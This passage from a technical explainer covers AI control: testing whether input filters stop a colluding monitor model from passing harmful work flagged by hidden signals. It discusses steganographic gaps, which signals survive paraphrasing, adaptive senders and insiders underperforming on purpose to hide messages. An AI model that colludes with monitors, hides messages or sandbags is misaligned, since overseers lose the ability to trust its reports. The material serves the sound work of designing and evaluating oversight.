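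Training can reduce the problem. Pinneri and Louizos trained each guard to give similar scores to all the paraphrases of a response. For LLaMA Guard 3 8B, the average reversal rate fell from 45% to 25%, while accuracy on a separate safety test rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. Training towards the plain average of the scores worked less well, because it pushed the guards towards calling everything safe. On unusual styles such as legal or pirate language, two of the guards reversed fewer of their confident "unsafe" verdicts after training, but more of their confident "safe" ones.

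### The missing figure

There seems to be no reliable published figure for how much accuracy an honest monitor loses when a filter redacts or paraphrases its whole input. The closest tests either reworded a single passage or deleted all of an agent's reasoning, and none involved monitoring for sabotage. In an early, small-scale red-team test, redaction was only partly effective against collusion. Without measuring the loss in accuracy, a developer cannot assume that the benefit of a filter outweighs it for a particular monitor and task.

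## Testing whether a filter does more good than harm

A filter that makes an honest monitor somewhat less accurate can still be worth using if it stops a colluding monitor from passing bad work. Developers have to measure both effects, because they can't infer one from the other.

### The four-cell comparison

The developer runs an honest monitor and a colluding monitor on the same outputs, with and without the filter. The table gives invented catch rates (the share of harmful outputs each monitor flags).

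| Monitor | Raw input | Filtered input |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 70% |
| Colluding | 10% | 50% |

An honest monitor scores 80% on raw input and 70% on filtered input, a loss of 10 points. Collusion lowers the score on raw input to 10%, and filtering raises it to 50%, a gain of 40 points. If the filter removed the signal completely, the two monitors would score the same on filtered input, so the remaining 20-point gap suggests that part of the signal gets through.

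A developer who tests only honest monitors sees only the top row. An honest monitor doesn't act on a collusion signal, so removing the signal cannot raise its catch rate. The test would show a 10-point drop in catch rate and no benefit, however well the filter blocked collusion. An honest monitor might improve for another reason, such as no longer recognising its own style, but that gain would not show whether the filter blocks collusion.

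The developer sets the threshold separately in each cell so that the monitor always flags the same share of harmless outputs, say 2%. Otherwise, a filter that made every patch look slightly more suspicious would seem to help because it raised the catch rate, even though lowering the threshold would have done the same.

Small tests can't measure these differences well. With 100 harmful outputs per cell, the 95% margin of error on the 10-point loss is about 12 points either way, so the filter might cause no loss. With 1,000 outputs per cell, the margin is about 4 points. Some of the outputs should be newly generated by the monitor itself, because fixed examples can understate bias.

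The developer also has to create the colluding monitor, for instance by instructing a copy of the monitor to pass any output that carries a known signal. The instruction might make the copy lenient in general. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* deals with a similar problem in groups of agents that vote. In 300 episodes, some agents received the same instructions as real colluders, plus a sentence saying they had decided not to go along. The rate of voting for the colluders' target was 4% in those episodes, 41% in 1,000 episodes of collusion, and 2% in 600 episodes where agents coordinated in private for honest reasons.

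A filter test can use the same control. A monitor that is told to collude but declines should catch about as many harmful outputs as the honest monitor. The colluding monitor should still flag harmful outputs that carry no signal. If it passes those too, it is lenient in general, and the filter has nothing to remove.

### The break-even probability

Let q be the probability that the monitor colludes. With the figures above, the expected catch rates are:

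raw input: 0.80(1 − q) + 0.10q

filtered input: 0.70(1 − q) + 0.50q

If q is the probability of collusion, filtering changes the expected catch rate by 0.40q − 0.10(1 − q), or 0.50q − 0.10. Filtering therefore raises the expected catch rate when q is above 20%. At q = 5%, it lowers the rate from 76.5% to 69%. At q = 50%, it raises the rate from 45% to 60%.

More generally, if the filter lowers an honest monitor's score by L points and raises a colluding monitor's score by G points, it breaks even when the probability that the monitor is colluding is L / (L + G).

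| Case | Cost L | Benefit G | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Gentler filter, same benefit | 2 | 40 | 5% |
| Harsher filter, same benefit | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Most signals survive, so the colluding monitor reaches only 20% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| No signal survives, so the colluding monitor reaches 70% | 10 | 60 | 14% |

A filter that makes an honest monitor more accurate is worth using even if collusion is very unlikely. Removing the agent's prose apparently had this effect in Anthropic's auto mode.

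The calculation assumes that every harmful output carries the signal. If only half of them do, and the monitor judges the rest honestly, filtering does more good than harm only when the probability of collusion exceeds 40%.

The break-even calculation also treats every missed output as equally bad, although a miss probably does more damage when the monitor colludes. If it does k times as much damage in that case, the break-even probability falls to L / (L + kG). With the original figures and k = 10, that is about 2.4%. The developer's guess about k can therefore matter as much as the guess about q.

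Nobody can estimate q by counting past cases. Copies of one model probably share the same hidden aims, so a million reviews by one monitor are much closer to one observation than to a million. Tests with instructed colluders don't help either, because the 41% above comes from agents that were told to collude.

Research on AI pricing agents, which might collude to keep prices high, shows how much measured collusion varies with the model and the test. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged a collusiveness score of +0.98 with two competing agents and +0.36 with three, while Llama 3.1 8B scored −2.20 and −1.57. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found that telling agents about monitoring usually reduced collusion only slightly, and one agent colluded significantly more after learning that someone would monitor its thoughts.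 A monitor's behaviour in a collusion test may be just as sensitive to details the developer considers minor.

The developer only needs to judge whether q is above the break-even point, not estimate it precisely. A developer who believes q is between 1% and 10% can reject a filter that breaks even at 20%, at least if all misses are equally bad. That belief isn't enough to decide whether to use a filter that breaks even at 2.4%.

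### The steganographic gap

The four-cell comparison requires a signal that the developer already knows. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that can also detect unknown signals. It compares how much a message helps an insider with how much it helps an outsider. The insider is a model, such as a copy of the policy model, that may be able to read hidden content. The outsider is a trusted model of similar ability that cannot.

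Both readers attempt a task to which the developer knows the right answers, once with the message and once without it. The message's usefulness to a reader is the improvement in that reader's score:

I = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X)

Here X is the task, Z is the message, Y is the right answer and U is the best average score the reader can achieve. The steganographic gap is the usefulness to the insider minus the usefulness to the outsider:

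Δ = I(insider) − I(outsider)

The normalised gap is the gap divided by I(insider), which gives the fraction of the message's usefulness that only the insider can access. A value of 0 means the outsider benefits as much as the insider, and 1 means the outsider doesn't benefit at all.

Suppose both readers must say which of two files contains a fault. Without the agent's note, each is right 50% of the time. The table shows invented results for the raw note and three filtered versions.

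| Version of the note | Insider right | Outsider right | Usefulness to insider | Usefulness to outsider | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 85% | 70% | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| Filter A | 69% | 68% | 19 | 18 | 1 |
| Filter B | 55% | 54% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Filter C | 85% | 84% | 35 | 34 | 1 |

All three filters cut the gap from 15 points to 1, but only filter A does what the developer wants, which is to remove the insider's advantage and leave the note almost as useful to an honest reader. Filter B removes most of the note's usefulness for everyone. Filter C makes the hidden content readable to the outsider. That would help someone investigating the policy model, but a colluding monitor could still read the content and act on it. The developer therefore has to check both usefulness figures as well as the gap.

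A gap of 1 point is also hard to distinguish from zero, because with 1,000 questions and independent errors, the margin of error is about 4 points either way.

Anwar and colleagues trained a small paraphraser similar to filter C. They rewarded it for shrinking the gap and penalised it when the insider's answer changed. The paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap by making the text clearer to the outsider.

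### How well the measure worked

To validate the measure, Anwar and colleagues hid known amounts of information in models' written reasoning. In one test, the same model played both readers, and the normalised gap rose steadily from 0 to 1 as the researchers made a larger share of the words unreadable to the outsider. They also trained three versions of a model to reason with different degrees of privacy. The normalised gap was about 0 when they paired a version with itself, and 0.92 when they paired the most private version with an ordinary one.

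The size of the gap depended on the task. With one set of partly unreadable reasoning, the gap was almost zero when readers had to answer the original question, but large when they had to say whether the reasoning mentioned being tested, so a developer who picks the wrong task can miss a signal completely.

The measure also misses signals that anyone can read. In one experiment, a model learned to convey a loan decision through its summary of the application, but the model it was trained from could read the cue just as well. Both models were correct about 88% of the time, so there was no positive gap and, by the paper's definition, no hidden message. But a colluding monitor could still act on a cue that everyone can see, such as the policy model's name, so finding no gap is not a substitute for testing whether the monitor flags bad work.

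The most serious difficulty is finding an outsider that matches the insider in everything except knowledge of the signal. If the outsider is weaker, the gap can be positive even when the message contains no hidden signal. In the paper's example, a message gives an open but unreliable clue. An insider that uses the clue well is right 69% of the time, while an outsider that always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time. The 19-point gap is due entirely to the difference in ability.

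A model closely related to the insider would match its ability better, but might also be able to read the signal. In an experiment with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 as the insider, the gaps were smaller for outsiders based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family could partly read the hidden content, although stricter safeguards in the newer model might also explain the difference.

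Choosing the outsider is a further problem in monitoring, because a developer with a trusted model as capable as the untrusted monitor would use that model instead. The outsider will probably be a somewhat weaker model, or one from another company that is unlikely to share the signal. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several outsiders of different abilities, because a gap that persists with the strongest ones is better evidence of hidden information.

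Even a capable outsider can do badly for an irrelevant reason. In one test, an outsider was right only 48% of the time because the summaries differed in style from those it had learned from. When it rewrote each summary in its own style before answering, its accuracy rose to 65% and the gap fell from 52 points to about 35.

The test can make the opposite error, missing a hidden message, if the insider does badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues argue that the insider couldn't just ignore the message, because that would look suspicious. It would have to match the outsider's performance, which is harder if the developer keeps the outsider's identity secret or uses several outsiders. These precautions don't rule out a careful deception. The test also misses any hidden message that the insider doesn't act on until the test is over.

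### Measuring a paraphraser with the gap

Anwar and colleagues also used the gap to test two paraphrasers. They planted six signals in loan summaries, two each in the layout, the wording and the meaning, and trained a model to read them. This insider was right every time on the original summaries, while a reader that relied on the applicants' finances could be right at most about 70% of the time. Another model then rewrote the summaries, either gently or with instructions to disrupt every possible signal. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

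| Where the signal was | Original | Gentle paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout, first signal | 52 | 51 | 13 |
| Layout, second signal | 34 | 29 | 8 |
| Wording, first signal | 28 | 12 | −32 |
| Wording, second signal | 27 | −23 | −21 |
| Meaning, first signal | 48 | 47 | 42 |
| Meaning, second signal | 28 | 29 | 30 |

Signals in the meaning survived both paraphrasers, as the theory of supraliminal channels predicts. The gentle paraphraser also left most of the layout signals intact.

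A negative gap means the insider did worse than the outsider because it kept relying on a signal that the paraphrase had corrupted. On the first wording signal, the insider was right only 38% of the time after aggressive paraphrasing, compared with about 50% for guessing. An insider that learned about the filter could reverse its answers and be right 62% of the time, so the paraphraser had not completely removed that signal.

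The aggressive paraphraser also degraded content more often than the gentle one, in 16% of paraphrases versus 3%, according to a model that compared them with the originals. One paraphrase changed yearly expenses to monthly expenses of the same amount, a twelvefold error.

On 2,000 summaries with no signal, aggressive paraphrasing lowered the outsider's overall accuracy only from 69% to 66%. But its accuracy on applications it should have rejected fell from 67% to 59%, while its accuracy on the others rose from 71% to 74%. A monitor affected in the same way would miss more harm, and an overall accuracy figure would largely hide this. This is another reason to compare catch rates at a fixed false-positive rate.

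### Testing filters singly and together

If a developer adds stripping and paraphrasing at once and the colluding monitor improves, either filter could be the cause. Medical researchers separate the effects of two treatments with a factorial trial, in which patients get one treatment, the other, both or neither. The same design works for filters. In this invented example, the first and last rows are the raw and filtered inputs from the four-cell comparison.

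| Filters | Honest monitor catches | Colluding monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% |
| Stripping | 78% | 15% |
| Paraphrasing | 76% | 30% |
| Both | 70% | 50% |

For a colluding monitor, stripping has a benefit of 5 points when used alone and 20 points when added to paraphrasing, so the average of 12.5 points is not accurate for either case. *Estimands for factorial trials* warns that pooled estimates of this kind can be biased when one treatment changes the effect of the other, and recommends comparing the four groups separately as a check. *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* asks researchers to state whether an effect is that of one treatment alone or of that treatment added to another.

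Each decision has its own break-even probability of collusion. Using both filters instead of none breaks even at 20%. Paraphrasing alone loses 4 points without collusion and gains 20 with it, so it breaks even at about 17%. Adding stripping loses another 6 points without collusion and gains another 20 with it, so that step breaks even at about 23%. If the probability of collusion is 20%, the developer should therefore paraphrase without stripping, even though using both filters would break even compared with using none.

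Testing filters only one at a time can also make useful filters look worthless. Suppose the policy model puts the same signal in both the layout and the wording. Either filter alone leaves one copy intact, so the colluding monitor still catches 10%. Using both filters might raise the catch rate to 50%.

The order in which filters run can also matter. If a filter strips bullet points and other punctuation before the paraphraser runs, the text may be harder to paraphrase, and the paraphraser may add new bullet points. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar problems when they trained models for safety, fairness or privacy, one goal after another. In 57 of 144 ordered combinations, the second defence achieved its goal but weakened the first.

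On one small Llama model, adding a privacy defence after a safety defence undid 31% of the safety gain. When the order was reversed, adding the safety defence slightly improved privacy. These defences change a model's weights rather than its input, and the researchers ran each combination only once, so the figures don't predict how often filters would conflict. But they show why a developer should measure each filter's effect against the input as it was just before that filter ran.

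A filter that runs only on suspicious outputs needs testing together with the detector that triggers it. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) planted messages in the word choice of 104 responses. Rewriting every response prevented full recovery of 103 messages. Rewriting only the responses flagged by a detector set to produce few false alarms did so for just one. A more sensitive setting raised that to 72 but also triggered rewriting of 35 of 104 responses that contained no message.

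This weakness doesn't show in the detector's overall results. Its AUROC was 0.90 across three kinds of hidden message, but 0.73 for messages hidden in word choice. Three quarters of the test set contained hidden messages, far more than a developer would expect in real work, so a detector that flagged everything would have had an F1 score of 0.86, close to the real detector's 0.89.

An average can also understate the damage to harmless text if it includes responses the system left unchanged. In a smaller test, the system rewrote 16 of 48 harmless responses. The average similarity to the originals was 0.987 across all 48, but 0.960 across the 16 rewritten ones.

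A policy model could learn which signals a filter misses. Dimgba and Williams simulated a sender that switched to another kind of message whenever one failed. By the fourth attempt, it got 12 of 48 messages through intact, compared with 6 for a sender that never switched. The difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, a developer should report results for each kind of signal, since a policy model needs only one that works.

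### Why finding no signal is weak evidence

A developer can find leaks in a filter by planting signals and checking whether any survive, but a filter that removes them all may still miss signals that weren't in the test.

Anwar and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any finite set of tasks, there can be a hidden message that produces no gap on any of them but produces one on another task. Adding tasks never lets more messages go undetected, so wider testing is still worthwhile. They also show that a message that is useless in a test can become useful once the insider learns a fact available only in real use. Whether the model is being tested could be such a fact.

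How much a clean result should reassure the developer depends on how many surviving signals the test would find. Suppose there is initially a 30% chance that a usable signal survives, and the test would find 40% of such signals and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance is

0.30 × 0.60 / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70) ≈ 20%.

With a test that finds 90% of surviving signals, the chance would fall to about 4%. A developer can measure how often a test finds planted signals, but signals a model invents itself may be harder to find.

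One decoder's failure is weak evidence that others would fail. In another part of the experiment by Dimgba and Williams, rewriting kept their decoder from fully recovering any of 104 messages of a different kind. The decoder still returned some fragments, but only 49.6% of the digits were right, about what guessing would give. They point out that another receiver might have recovered something. Even for the same decoder and kind of message, zero successes in 104 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

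A test can also find no sign of hidden information because the filter failed to remove it. To check whether Claude Opus 4.6 had learned to hide information in its reasoning, Anthropic trained copies of an earlier version of the model on either the original reasoning or paraphrases of it. If the hidden information mattered and paraphrasing removed it, the copies trained on paraphrases should do worse. Anwar and colleagues object that equal performance could mean either that nothing was hidden or that the hidden information survived the paraphrase. Worse performance is ambiguous too, because the paraphraser may have removed ordinary reasoning. Either result would be easier to interpret if testers first planted a known signal and checked that the paraphraser removed it without damaging the rest of the text.
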